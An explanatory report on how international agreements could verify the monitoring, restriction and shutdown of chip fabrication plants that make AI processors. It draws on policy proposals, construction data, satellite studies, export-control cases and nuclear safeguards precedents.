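# Verifying the monitoring and shutdown of semiconductor fabrication plants

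## Chip factories and the proposals to monitor or close them

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A small number of fabs make the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Some researchers have proposed an international agreement on AI that would limit what these fabs produce or close them. Each state would want to check that the others were complying, since a state that secretly kept making chips could gain a large advantage over those that stopped. No such agreement is reported to be in force, so the account of inspections and closures below is based on proposals. Most of their precedents come from the control of nuclear, chemical and missile weapons.

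### From blank wafer to AI chip

An AI chip starts as a wafer of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across, which a specialist supplier has cut from a single crystal and polished. The fab builds the circuit on it in layers. For each layer, a deposition machine lays down a thin film of metal, insulator or semiconductor, and another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. A lithography machine then uses a patterned plate, called a mask, to project a pattern onto the resist. A developing chemical washes away part of the resist, and an etching machine removes the film uncovered there. Between these steps, other machines fire ions into the silicon to change how it conducts, grind the surface flat, clean it and measure it. The work takes place in a cleanroom, a hall with filtered air and steady temperature and humidity, because a speck of dust can ruin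 a chip.

Lithography limits how fine a chip's pattern can be. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. A fab that has only DUV machines can approach the finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but this adds steps and usually produces more faulty chips. A state without EUV machines can therefore still make AI chips, but more slowly and at greater cost.

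After the last layer is added, the fab tests the wafer, and a saw cuts it into individual chips, called dies. To be useful for large AI models, a processor die needs fast memory beside it, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Separate fabs make the memory dies, which are then stacked and wired together vertically. A packaging plant mounts the processor die and several HBM stacks side by side on a base with very dense wiring, then tests the assembled package before it goes into a server. An agreement could apply at any of these places.

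A wafer of advanced chips spends roughly 10 to 17 weeks in the fab, based on an industry rule of thumb of one to one and a half days per masked layer and a design with perhaps 70 to 80 such layers. Packaging and testing add more time. An inspector who came once a month would therefore find any given wafer on the line at least twice. A closed fab that reopened with only blank wafers would need about a full cycle to make its first chips, even if every machine worked. Unless the owner had stored half-finished wafers, the cycle time is therefore the minimum restart time, meaning the time from a decision to reopen a fab to its first usable chips.

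### The firms at each step

Very few firms can do this work at the leading edge. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the supply chain as of 2025. NVIDIA, an American company, designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced processor dies used in them. It makes most of these dies with versions of its five-nanometre process (now the name of a generation of technology, no longer a measurement of any part of the chip), which probably only two or three plants support. ASML of the Netherlands is the sole maker of EUV machines. Two or three companies dominate HBM, and the main suppliers are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The other steps are somewhat less concentrated. Two Japanese firms, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, lead in wafers, while Applied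 Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron are the largest suppliers of deposition and etching machines.

Two papers from 2026 also describe a concentrated industry, but they give no new market shares. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists TSMC, Intel, Samsung and China's SMIC among the few companies that fabricate cutting-edge chips, and names Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA as suppliers of the design software. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, reports only a handful of fabs, packaging facilities and HBM producers worldwide.

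The number of fabs an agreement would have to cover depends on how broadly it defines an advanced fab. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, refer to "dozens of highly advanced chip fabs", whereas only two or three plants support TSMC's five-nanometre process. A narrow agreement would cover nearly all of today's output but leave out many plants that could take over the work with older machines, at lower yields.

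This concentration may also not last. Scher and colleagues concede that China has an emerging supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese firms were ordering few of NVIDIA's H200 chips as they tried to build their own "chip stack", and that they were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent speaks for one of the two competitors, so his estimate deserves some caution. Whatever the gap, if the Chinese effort succeeds, an agreement will have to cover two supply chains, one of them inside a country that outsiders find harder to observe.

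### What a verifier would have to establish

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. The report also explains why so much of this literature focuses on chip factories. A state could train a forbidden model across many modest data centres, any one of which might be hard to find, but the chips in all of them would have come through a narrow supply chain. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips and their supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers".

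Verifying an agreement on fabs requires answering three questions. Has the other state built a fab it has not reported? Do its reported fabs make only what the agreement allows? Have its closed fabs stayed closed?

Finding unreported fabs, monitoring running ones, and confirming that closed ones stay closed require different evidence. The search for an unreported fab has to cover a whole territory, and it can never prove that none exists, only make it increasingly unlikely that something so large has escaped notice. A running fab's location is known, but it may make permitted and forbidden chips on the same machines in the same week, so overhead images reveal little about whether it is complying. A closed fab's location is also known, and there should be no activity there. That has to remain true for years, however, and the owner can restart production if the machines are still on the floor.

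Most of the vocabulary comes from arms control. A declared facility is a site that a state has reported under an agreement, and an undeclared facility is one that it has not. "National technical means" usually refers to a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, which it uses without the other side's help. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) also apply the term to whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence, because these too require the suspected state to grant little or no access.

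In a routine inspection, inspectors visit a declared site under agreed rules. In a challenge inspection, they visit a suspect site, declared or not, at another party's request. Wasil and colleagues base their version of this on the short-notice inspections of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Under continuous monitoring, inspectors are always present. Portal monitoring is a lighter variant in which they check everything that passes through the gates but need not see the production floor. Material accountancy compares what entered a site with what left, what was lost and what remains, to find what is missing.

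Breakout is a rapid return to forbidden production by a state that has decided to break an agreement. Scher and colleagues use the word more broadly, for an open attempt to build a superintelligent AI before anyone can intervene. In both senses, detection alone does not solve the problem. A state that breaks out may not bother to hide, and the outcome depends on whether other states can respond before it succeeds.

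### What the proposals contain

Wasil and colleagues examine ten methods for detecting unauthorised AI training and unauthorised data centres. One is inspecting fabs to learn how many chips of each kind are being made. Inspectors would check which machines a plant has, since an EUV machine shows what generation of chip the plant could make. They could work out an upper bound on output from the floor area and the number of lithography machines. They could also sample chips, some of them half-finished, to see whether the design includes a required governance feature. The paper lists one way to defeat such inspections, which is to conceal unauthorised manufacturing capability. Inspecting declared fabs would not be enough to detect this, because the concealed production may be somewhere else.

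In a July 2025 workshop paper, Barnett and colleagues go further and consider how governments could halt dangerous AI work altogether. They list five measures that apply to chip manufacturing and rate the technological readiness of each. "High" means there are no technological hurdles, "medium" means real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means there is no working prototype and important aspects are still undefined.

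| Measure | What it would involve | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for new fabs | Surveillance of industrial development to detect construction | High |
| Control of equipment and materials | Limits on access to, for example, EUV machines and silicon wafers | Medium |
| Surveillance and inspection of fabs | Checks on site that output stays under a cap, or that the fab makes only authorised designs | Medium |
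| Verified shutdown | Deactivation of particular fabs, with confirmation from satellite images, electricity monitoring and the like | High |
| Checks on governance hardware | Proof that new AI chips carry built-in features through which an authority can locate or restrict them | Low |

As the three questions above suggest, the grades are highest where the verifier looks for a large physical event (either the construction or the shutdown of a plant) and lower where the verifier must judge what a working plant is doing. But the scale rates only the technology. A "high" grade does not mean that a state would consent to the measure or that the measure would reliably catch a determined cheat, and Barnett and colleagues call their assessments preliminary best estimates. Other evidence is needed to judge whether the two "high" grades hold up against a state that tries to hide a fab or restart one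 quietly.

One plan they assess is a Chip Production Moratorium, a global pause in the production of new AI chips. They think it is feasible because semiconductor production is costly, large and fragile. However, its value depends on how soon it begins, because a moratorium on new chips would not restrict those already in use. They cite forecasts that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. The plan includes controls on existing chips and on research into better algorithms as helpful extensions.

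The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, from November 2025, is the most detailed text on the subject. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body that coordinates inspections and an executive council whose initial members are those two states. Article VI allows AI chip production to continue under monitoring, which starts with the fabrication of processors and HBM and continues through testing, packaging and assembly until the chip is in a declared data centre. If tracking is not feasible or not in place at a plant, AI chip production there halts until the technical body declares the arrangements acceptable.

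Under the article, a sale of AI chips between member states is presumed approved, while a sale of the equipment to make them needs the consensus of the executive council. Equipment is treated more strictly because an AI chip is useful for a few years, while a fab can go on producing for many. Scher and colleagues worry especially about a country that joins, builds up a supply chain with the members' approval, and then leaves. For the same reason, the council may cap total annual production at a level that replaces ageing chips and allows modest growth but prevents stockpiling.

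Two provisions seem underdeveloped. The definitions of an AI chip and a production facility, and the methods of monitoring, are left to unwritten annexes, though inspectors and factory owners would disagree about these points. When a monitored plant closes or changes its use, the technical body oversees the process and, if satisfied, ends the monitoring requirement. That may be reasonable if the plant's machines have been scrapped, but if a fab still has its tools, satellites and challenge inspections would have to verify that it stays closed.

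Taiwan poses a further difficulty because the most important plants belong to TSMC, a Taiwanese company, and many states do not recognise Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and open to inspection, much as it adheres to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without being a party.

These three proposals are not fully independent of one another, so their agreement is weak evidence that the measures would work. Barnett is a co-author of all three, Scher and Abecassis of two, and the two later papers come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that argues for halting the development of superintelligence. *How to Catch a GPU* includes the same rule as Article VI, that production stops at any fab that inspectors cannot track, and cites work by Scher and colleagues for it.

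### Stopping production or watching it

The moratorium would stop the production of AI chips, while Article VI, which shares authors and a purpose with it, would let production continue. The case for stopping production is largely that a halt would be easier to verify. Nobody would have to establish where each chip went or what its owner is computing with it, only that no new cutting-edge chips appear. Barnett and colleagues believe rival states could check this independently and "with ease". They add that a state might impose such a halt unilaterally as a last resort. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, calls a stop to new AI chips simple and predicts that fairly light monitoring of a few key suppliers would prevent a secret supply chain. It also warns readers not to treat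 its ideas as authoritative.

Scher and colleagues give two reasons for letting production continue. Chips have large benefits in uses that the agreement allows, such as running existing AI models. Letting members make and own chips also rewards them for joining, much as states without nuclear weapons may have civil nuclear plants if they accept inspectors. But continued production would also let a member that withdrew resume prohibited AI development sooner. It would already have chips in its data centres and working fabs to make more, whereas if the world had dismantled both, recovering that capacity might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and answer that strong verification, with the will to enforce it, should be enough. If monitoring and preventing smuggling prove infeasible, their fallback is a ban on all new AI chips.

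Even that ban would need some monitoring, as they point out, to make sure that plants are making only other kinds of chip or have shut down. Advanced fabs also make processors for phones, and a government that agreed to stop producing AI chips would have a strong commercial reason to keep those lines running. If a fab closes entirely, outside observation may provide much of the evidence needed. If it stays open for phone chips, the verifier has to distinguish them from AI chips, by the amount of attached memory among other signs. That again requires inspections, which Barnett and colleagues grade only "medium". The claim that a moratorium is easy to verify therefore applies only to a complete shutdown, which is also the most expensive version of the plan.

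Undeclared fabs threaten both plans. *How to Catch a GPU* judges that a covert fab for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because such a plant is so large and complex, but that this protection weakens if an agreement has to cover progressively less powerful chips, which simpler factories can make. Even so, the paper expects hidden stocks of computing power to become the harder problem first, because a fab remains larger and easier to spot than a data centre that matters at the same threshold. It recommends tracking the manufacturing equipment as well as the chips.

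### What governments have agreed

Official diplomacy in 2026 has addressed AI incidents but not chip factories. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September, and that the talks left out chip export controls. After the summit in Washington later that week, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House used its preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese State Council referred to AI. Neither passage mentions chips, fabs or inspections.

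In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said the dialogue aimed for prompt warnings about serious incidents, an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, and human judgment in command of the technology. His remarks appear in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety at a further summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) from BigGo Finance, a news aggregator whose phrase may overstate what happened. Bessent's statement that both sides want a human involved in any major military operation is better attested, since The Straits Times carried it from Reuters. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to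 contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

The US and Chinese governments are moving apart on chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American AI chips through data centres in third countries. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Export controls restrict who obtains chips and the machines that make them, and later proposals draw on experience with these controls. But one side imposes them on the other, and they give neither side a right to inspect a fab.

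VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the US-China relationship will allow. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even for the incident channel, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Monitoring a fab would require much more, starting with a list of the fabs.

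## Detecting the construction of a new fab

A list of declared fabs is worth little unless other states can find a fab left off it. The best time to find one is during construction, because that takes about two years and the building has no roof for part of that time. No state is known to have searched for a secret fab under an agreement, so the evidence comes from commercial building projects, a satellite study of data centres, reports on Chinese fabs under American export controls, and the search for secret nuclear plants.

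### How long a fab takes to build

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) uses an industry database to examine about 635 fabs that companies built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. On average, production started 682 days after construction began.

| Region | Average days from construction start to production, 1990–2020 |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 |
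| China | 701 |
| Americas | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |

The average construction time in the United States rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the Chinese average fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. Chinese fabs that could start at least 100,000 wafers a month took 655 days on average, so very large plants do not necessarily take longer to build than small ones. Even at the Japanese average, a satellite that photographed a site once a month would capture it about 19 times before production began.

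These averages exclude planning and permit time, as well as extensions to existing fabs, which may be quicker. They also combine simple plants with advanced ones. *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that recent projects in the United States have run late. TSMC's first fab in Arizona slipped from 2024 to 2025, Micron's in New York from 2028 to 2030, and Intel's in Ohio from 2026 to 2030. Some companies were waiting for subsidies or customers. A government building in secret would need neither, but it would still need workers who could install the machines, and TSMC blamed its delay on a shortage of such workers.

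### From cleared land to installed machines

A commercial fab needs a lot of land. Samsung's site in Austin, Texas, covers 640 acres, and VerWey notes that chipmakers often buy more land than they need at first. They prefer sites away from earthquake zones, highways and railways, because slight vibrations disturb the machines, but they also want skilled workers and an international airport nearby. A verifier could use these preferences to decide where to look first, but they are not firm rules. Taiwan and Japan have many fabs despite frequent earthquakes, because engineers have learned to isolate the machines from the ground.

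In an open country, the first signs of a new fab are usually documents such as permit applications and job advertisements. An American fab may need permits for air pollution, storm water and the filling of wetlands, and its owner may have to persuade a town board to change the zoning. Micron's plan to fill more than 200 acres of wetland in New York required a federal review, and the project later faced legal challenges. Hiring can start even earlier. A 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that chip companies began recruiting in June 2021 in anticipation of subsidies that became law in August 2022. These records are less useful in the countries most likely to build a secret fab, because their governments could waive the permits and forbid the job advertisements. Even in the United States, Congress has exempted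 some subsidised fabs from environmental review to speed them up.

After laying the foundations, builders make the part of a fab that least resembles an ordinary factory. The floor that carries the machines is usually a thick concrete slab on closely spaced columns, stiff enough to keep vibration far below what a person could feel. It often has a regular grid of holes, because fans in the ceiling push filtered air down through the cleanroom and out through the floor. The service floor below, often called the subfab, holds vacuum pumps, power supplies, pipes and equipment that treats exhaust gases. Until the roof goes on, probably a period of a few months, a sharp satellite image could show the column grid and perhaps the perforated slab. A builder who knew this could roof the building early or work under a temporary cover, though either would slow construction.

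The equipment around the building is harder to hide. A fab uses large amounts of very pure nitrogen, which a supplier often makes next door by distilling air in a tall column. After TSMC announced its Arizona fab, several of its Taiwanese suppliers of gases and chemicals said they would set up nearby. A modern fab also uses around five million gallons of water a day, by one estimate, so it needs equipment to purify water and treat waste. It also needs an electrical substation. A chemical plant may have any of these features, but finding all of them beside a large, deep building with few windows is more suspicious.

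The equipment arrives last and accounts for most of a fab's capital cost, with the building making up 20 to 40 percent. Ordinary satellite images cannot show the equipment once it is indoors, but its delivery is conspicuous. ASML says that one of its EUV machines travels in 40 freight containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Specialists then have to install it. When TSMC planned to bring such workers from Taiwan to Arizona in 2023, a council of local building unions publicly objected. A secret project would avoid such a dispute, but it would draw on the same small pool of specialists, and an intelligence agency might notice when they left their usual jobs. Orders for the scarcest machines could reveal the project even earlier, since buyers often place them a year or more ahead.

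This sequence would let a state openly build an empty shell, declare it as a plant for older chips, and decide only later to fill it with forbidden machines. Such a project need not look odd, since TSMC is building an advanced fab next to its existing fab for older chips in Kumamoto, Japan. An agreement would have to specify whether an empty cleanroom counts as a fab.

### A satellite test on two data centres

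The most closely related published test of satellite monitoring looked at data centres. For the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026), a trained imagery analyst examined visible-light satellite images of one data centre under construction and one in operation.

The analyst compared images of the site under construction, at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. A picture from 3 May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards, five months before Khazna announced the project. On 14 October, the day before the announcement, a free image with a resolution of only ten metres per pixel showed the outline of the site and disturbed ground. Khazna said on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have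 been nearing completion only in August. The company had also promised to open by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it moved the end of the first phase to December 2026.

At xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, the analyst identified the main hall, the cooling equipment, the gas turbines and three substations. One substation was about as large as a neighbouring one rated at 150 megawatts, so the analyst inferred that it had a similar capacity. This estimate broadly matched the local utility's figures. Photographs taken from an aeroplane had already shown 35 gas turbines on the site, although the permits covered only 15.

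Much of this also applies to fabs, which go through the same stages of construction, from clearing and foundations to steel, roof, cladding and utilities. An analyst could use these stages to judge how far a project had come. The study suggests that images of an open foundation may also show where a data centre's rows of computers will stand, and a fab's slab might be similarly informative. But the study's analyst already knew where both data centres were, and neither company was trying to hide its building from satellites. The study warns that satellite imagery is poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, because the buildings can look generic and smaller ones may sit inside existing premises. It is good evidence that satellites can follow a known or suspected site, but much weaker evidence that they would find an unknown one.

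A classifier by Joshua Clymer (2025) comes closer to a search. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images and missed all four of the smaller ones. A large advanced fab would draw more than 10 megawatts, so the result is mildly encouraging. However, a data centre of that size stands out because it has large cooling equipment on a fairly small building. A large fab also has chillers and cooling towers, but so do many other very large buildings, so this equipment would be less useful for identifying a fab. A search across a whole country would also produce false alarms.

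### Chinese fabs in plain view

Since October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of the machines needed for advanced chip production, Chinese chipmakers have had a strong reason to conceal such production. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), from the commercial chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how some of them have responded.

They report that an enclosed bridge joins two buildings of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. An automated overhead track can carry wafers across the bridge, so for production purposes the buildings form one cleanroom. US export rules treated them as separate. The US government had put one building, which worked on advanced chips, on its Entity List, which meant suppliers needed a licence to sell it American technology. The other could import many machines freely because it officially ran only older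 processes.

Patel and colleagues found similar pairs among companies that they link to Huawei, the Chinese electronics group. Pengjin High-Tech, which was not on the list, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed advanced chipmaker. Another company, Pensun, had a new fab next to SMIC in Shenzhen. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

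None of these buildings was secret. Patel and colleagues include satellite photographs of several, and Nikkei Asia, Bloomberg and a committee of the US House of Representatives had already drawn attention to the Huawei network. Patel and colleagues assume that wafers and machines cross the bridge or the street, mainly because it would be so easy and useful, but this is disputed. They also argue for tighter export controls, and their figure for Huawei's spending is their own estimate.

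A state that wants forbidden chips may find it easier to disguise a fab's purpose or ownership than its existence. Satellites can help a little by showing a bridge between two buildings, which gives inspectors good reason to treat the buildings as one plant, but they cannot show what crosses the bridge.

### Why most suspects would be innocent

A search for an unreported fab would cover many large industrial sites, nearly all of them innocent. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a country has 2,000 such sites and that one is a secret fab. Analysts screen them all with satellite images, using a method that catches 90 percent of fabs and wrongly flags 2 percent of other sites. On average they will flag 40 innocent sites (2 percent of 1,999) and 0.9 of a fab. The share of flagged sites that are fabs is therefore

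0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 40) ≈ 0.022, or about 2 percent.

Suppose the analysts also have another signal, such as deliveries of specialised gases. It has the same error rates as the satellite screen, but its errors are independent of the screen's. The analysts keep only the sites that show both signals, and inspectors visit those. An advanced fab is hard to mistake from the inside, so assume the inspectors recognise one 99 percent of the time and wrongly identify one in every 1,000 other sites as an advanced fab.

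| Steps completed | Innocent sites still on the list (average) | Chance that the fab is still on the list | Share of listed sites that are fabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,999 | 100% | 0.05% |
| Satellite screen | 40 | 90% | 2% |
| Screen and gas deliveries | 0.8 | 81% | 50% |
| Screen, gas deliveries and inspection | Under 0.001 | 80% | Over 99% |

The inspectors could ignore the gas deliveries and visit all of the roughly 41 flagged sites. Skipping that test would raise their chance of finding the fab from 80 to 89 percent, because each extra test might wrongly rule it out. But that many challenge inspections would be a lot to ask. Baker (2023) reports in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the main nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow allowed between 10 and 28 inspections a year, and those were of declared sites. Baker describes a similar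 two-stage approach in nuclear verification, where cheap methods with many false alarms identify suspicious cases and expensive, reliable ones settle them.

The gain from checking gas deliveries depends on whether they are independent of the satellite images. A display-screen factory also has a cleanroom and buys some of the same gases, so both tests could flag it. If half of the wrongly flagged sites were of this kind, about 20 would stay on the list, and only 4 percent of the listed sites would be fabs. The best additional signal is one that a similar-looking factory that isn't a fab would not produce, such as an order for advanced lithography machines or a tip from an employee.

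Suppose other states think there is a 10 percent chance that a secret fab exists. Using the same numbers, a search through all these steps that found nothing would lower their estimate to about 2 percent if the builder made no special effort to hide the fab. If concealment cut the satellite screen's hit rate from 90 percent to 30 percent, the same fruitless search would lower the estimate only to between 7 and 8 percent.

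### Who found the secret nuclear plants

The longest record of searching for undeclared plants comes from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States that join the treaty without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. These agreements aim to verify that nuclear material at declared plants stays in peaceful use. They gave inspectors little power to look elsewhere. Experts whom Baker cites say this was partly because the negotiators tended to assume that national intelligence agencies would notice and report a secret plant.

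Iraq built secret facilities under such an agreement and came close to making a weapon. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the United Nations Security Council had given them far greater powers than usual. Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. Western intelligence agencies told the IAEA about it after the attack, and the agency did not conclude until 2011 that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

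Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz became public in 2002, before it was finished. Many accounts credit an Iranian opposition group, but Baker finds the case compelling that American intelligence had tipped off the IAEA first. In 2009, Iran notified the agency of another enrichment plant, at Fordow, reportedly after learning that Western intelligence had discovered it. North Korea is a partial exception. The IAEA's own initial inspections, in 1992, found that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared, but American tips led the agency to the undeclared sites.

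Baker therefore concludes that intelligence tips mattered more than routine inspection. The IAEA began investigating three of these four countries mainly or entirely because of tips, and its routine procedures did not lead it to the hidden plants in any of the four. Intelligence agencies can recruit spies, intercept communications, follow purchases and take sharper satellite pictures. Baker suggests that the inspectors were still important because an accusation by a rival's secret service may not be credible until an international body has checked it.

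Four countries are a small sample, and the record omits any plant that nobody found. It also does not show that routine inspection must always fail, since the safeguards agreements were not designed to search for undeclared plants. After Iraq, governments tried to close that gap with the Additional Protocol, which over half of the treaty's members without nuclear weapons have adopted. A state that adopts it must also report its uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make equipment such as centrifuges, and the other buildings on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these with 24 hours' notice and can ask to take environmental samples anywhere in the country. A state that cannot provide access must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy them another way.

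Similar rules would suit fabs. A duty to report neighbouring buildings would cover the buildings at both ends of SMIC's bridge, and a duty to report equipment factories would cover the makers of lithography machines. With 24 hours' notice, a fab's owner might be able to remove wafers and documents, but probably not a machine that fills 40 freight containers.

The Additional Protocol has had few tests. Baker reports no known case of a state trying to build or run a secret plant for making nuclear fuel while the protocol was in force. The protocol did help inspectors in Iran, who took samples at three suspect sites and found uranium particles that the government struggled to explain, but tips had led them to at least some of those sites. The IAEA is also slow to rule out secret activity. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements in force had undeclared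 materials or activities.

### Why a centrifuge plant is harder to find

A large fab should be easier to find than some of these nuclear plants. *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (Habib, 2007) considers a plant with 1,000 centrifuges of a Pakistani design. It could produce 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, roughly what the IAEA considers enough for one bomb. The plant would need about 200 kilowatts of power and 500 square metres of floor. It would release almost nothing, because the gas in its pipes is below atmospheric pressure, so any leak draws air in.

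Habib calculated whether the magnetic field of the centrifuge motors would reveal such a plant. A sensor could detect the unshielded field from half a kilometre to three kilometres away, depending on the background noise and the number of centrifuges. An aluminium casing 10 millimetres thick would reduce the range to a few hundred metres, and a 50-millimetre casing would reduce it to less than ten metres. Inspectors would therefore need to know roughly where the plant was before they could detect it this way.

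By contrast, a leading-edge fab can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes, or about 60 megawatts at typical American consumption. That is 300 times as much as Habib's plant, partly because even one bomb a year is dangerous, whereas a fab would have to make thousands of AI chips to be a danger.

Nuclear inspectors can swab for the traces of uranium that enrichment leaves, but Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. To confirm that a building was a fab, inspectors would probably have to see its machines, its wafers or the fittings left behind.

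### Whether a secret fab is feasible today

*How to Catch a GPU* gives no source or calculation for its claim that a covert fab for frontier AI chips is infeasible today. The claim is plausible for a commercial-scale fab on open land, because the fab would have to escape notice for about two years while hundreds of machines and their installers arrived. However, a state that wanted to hide its fab could avoid open land or build on a much smaller scale.

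Converting an existing building would avoid the land clearing and exposed slab that satellites could see. An ordinary warehouse would be a poor choice because its floor would vibrate too much and it would have no service floor. The owner would also have to add gas, water and power on a scale that satellites might notice. A building that already has a cleanroom is a better candidate. Singapore's government offers chip companies ready-built premises with high ceilings, chilled water, a bulk gas supply and protection against vibration. A display factory or an older fab would have many of the same features, and there are many of them. VerWey counts 95 new fab projects in China between 2010 and 2020 alone. Upgrading one might leave little trace outside. Intel once made 150 to 200 changes to the equipment and processes at an Oregon fab without having to notify environmental regulators, because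 it had a flexible air permit.

A verifier could list every large cleanroom, whatever it makes, when the agreement begins, and require notice of major changes. This would extend the agreement to industries unrelated to AI, but it would leave a cheat with fewer buildings to use.

A small line is more troubling. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 60 AI processor dies of the largest size. If a secret line started 1,000 wafers a month and only one die in five worked, it would make roughly 12,000 good dies a month, or 144,000 a year. The largest fabs in VerWey's data produce 100 times as many wafers. Even at 100 wafers a month, the line would make about 14,000 good dies a year. It might not even need EUV machines. SMIC, which has none, has used tens of thousands of wafers to make processor dies for Huawei's AI chips, according to Patel and colleagues, although its yields are rumoured to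 be poor. Chips from an older process would each perform less computation, and the state would also need high-bandwidth memory and somewhere to package the chips.

A fab does not shrink in proportion to its output, because even the smallest line needs at least one of every kind of machine, and an advanced process uses dozens of kinds. With only one of each, a single breakdown could stop production. The line would also need experienced engineers, spare parts and many months of trial runs before it made anything useful, and each of these would increase the number of people who knew about the secret fab.

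It is therefore too strong to call secretly building a small production line in an existing cleanroom "infeasible". The line might use less than 10 megawatts, the level below which Clymer's classifier missed every data centre, and the building's exterior would not need to change. Satellites alone would probably miss it. The owner would be more likely to be caught acquiring the machines, because very few companies make them and those companies know who their customers are.

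## Tracking and restricting chipmaking machines

A fab needs hundreds of machines of dozens of kinds, too many for inspectors to track all of them equally closely. Lithography machines are the best place to start because they are few and very large, and one company makes almost all of them and usually continues to service them. No international body is known to keep a register of chipmaking machines. The evidence on whether such a register would work comes from company accounts, export controls on sales to China, and the monitoring of Iran's centrifuges.

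### Why lithography machines are the best to count

ASML sold 327 lithography machines in 2025, 27 of them second-hand (ASML 2026). Tom's Hardware reported that 48 were EUV machines and 131 were immersion DUV machines, which put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. The other 148 were simpler. An inspectorate that tracked only EUV and immersion DUV machines, the types used for the finest layers, would have had about 180 new machines to register that year, whereas AI chips sell in the millions.

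ASML has no commercial rival in EUV. It also ships about 90 percent of immersion DUV machines, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), in which Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argue for tighter export controls. Nikon of Japan supplies most of the rest. The two companies' sales records would therefore show where nearly all these machines first went, apart from the few that Chinese firms have begun to build.

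The machines are also hard to move. The most advanced EUV models weigh 180 tons, and a typical EUV machine costs around $250 million, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). ASML ships them in pieces, and its engineers normally reassemble them at the customer's plant and spend months adjusting them.

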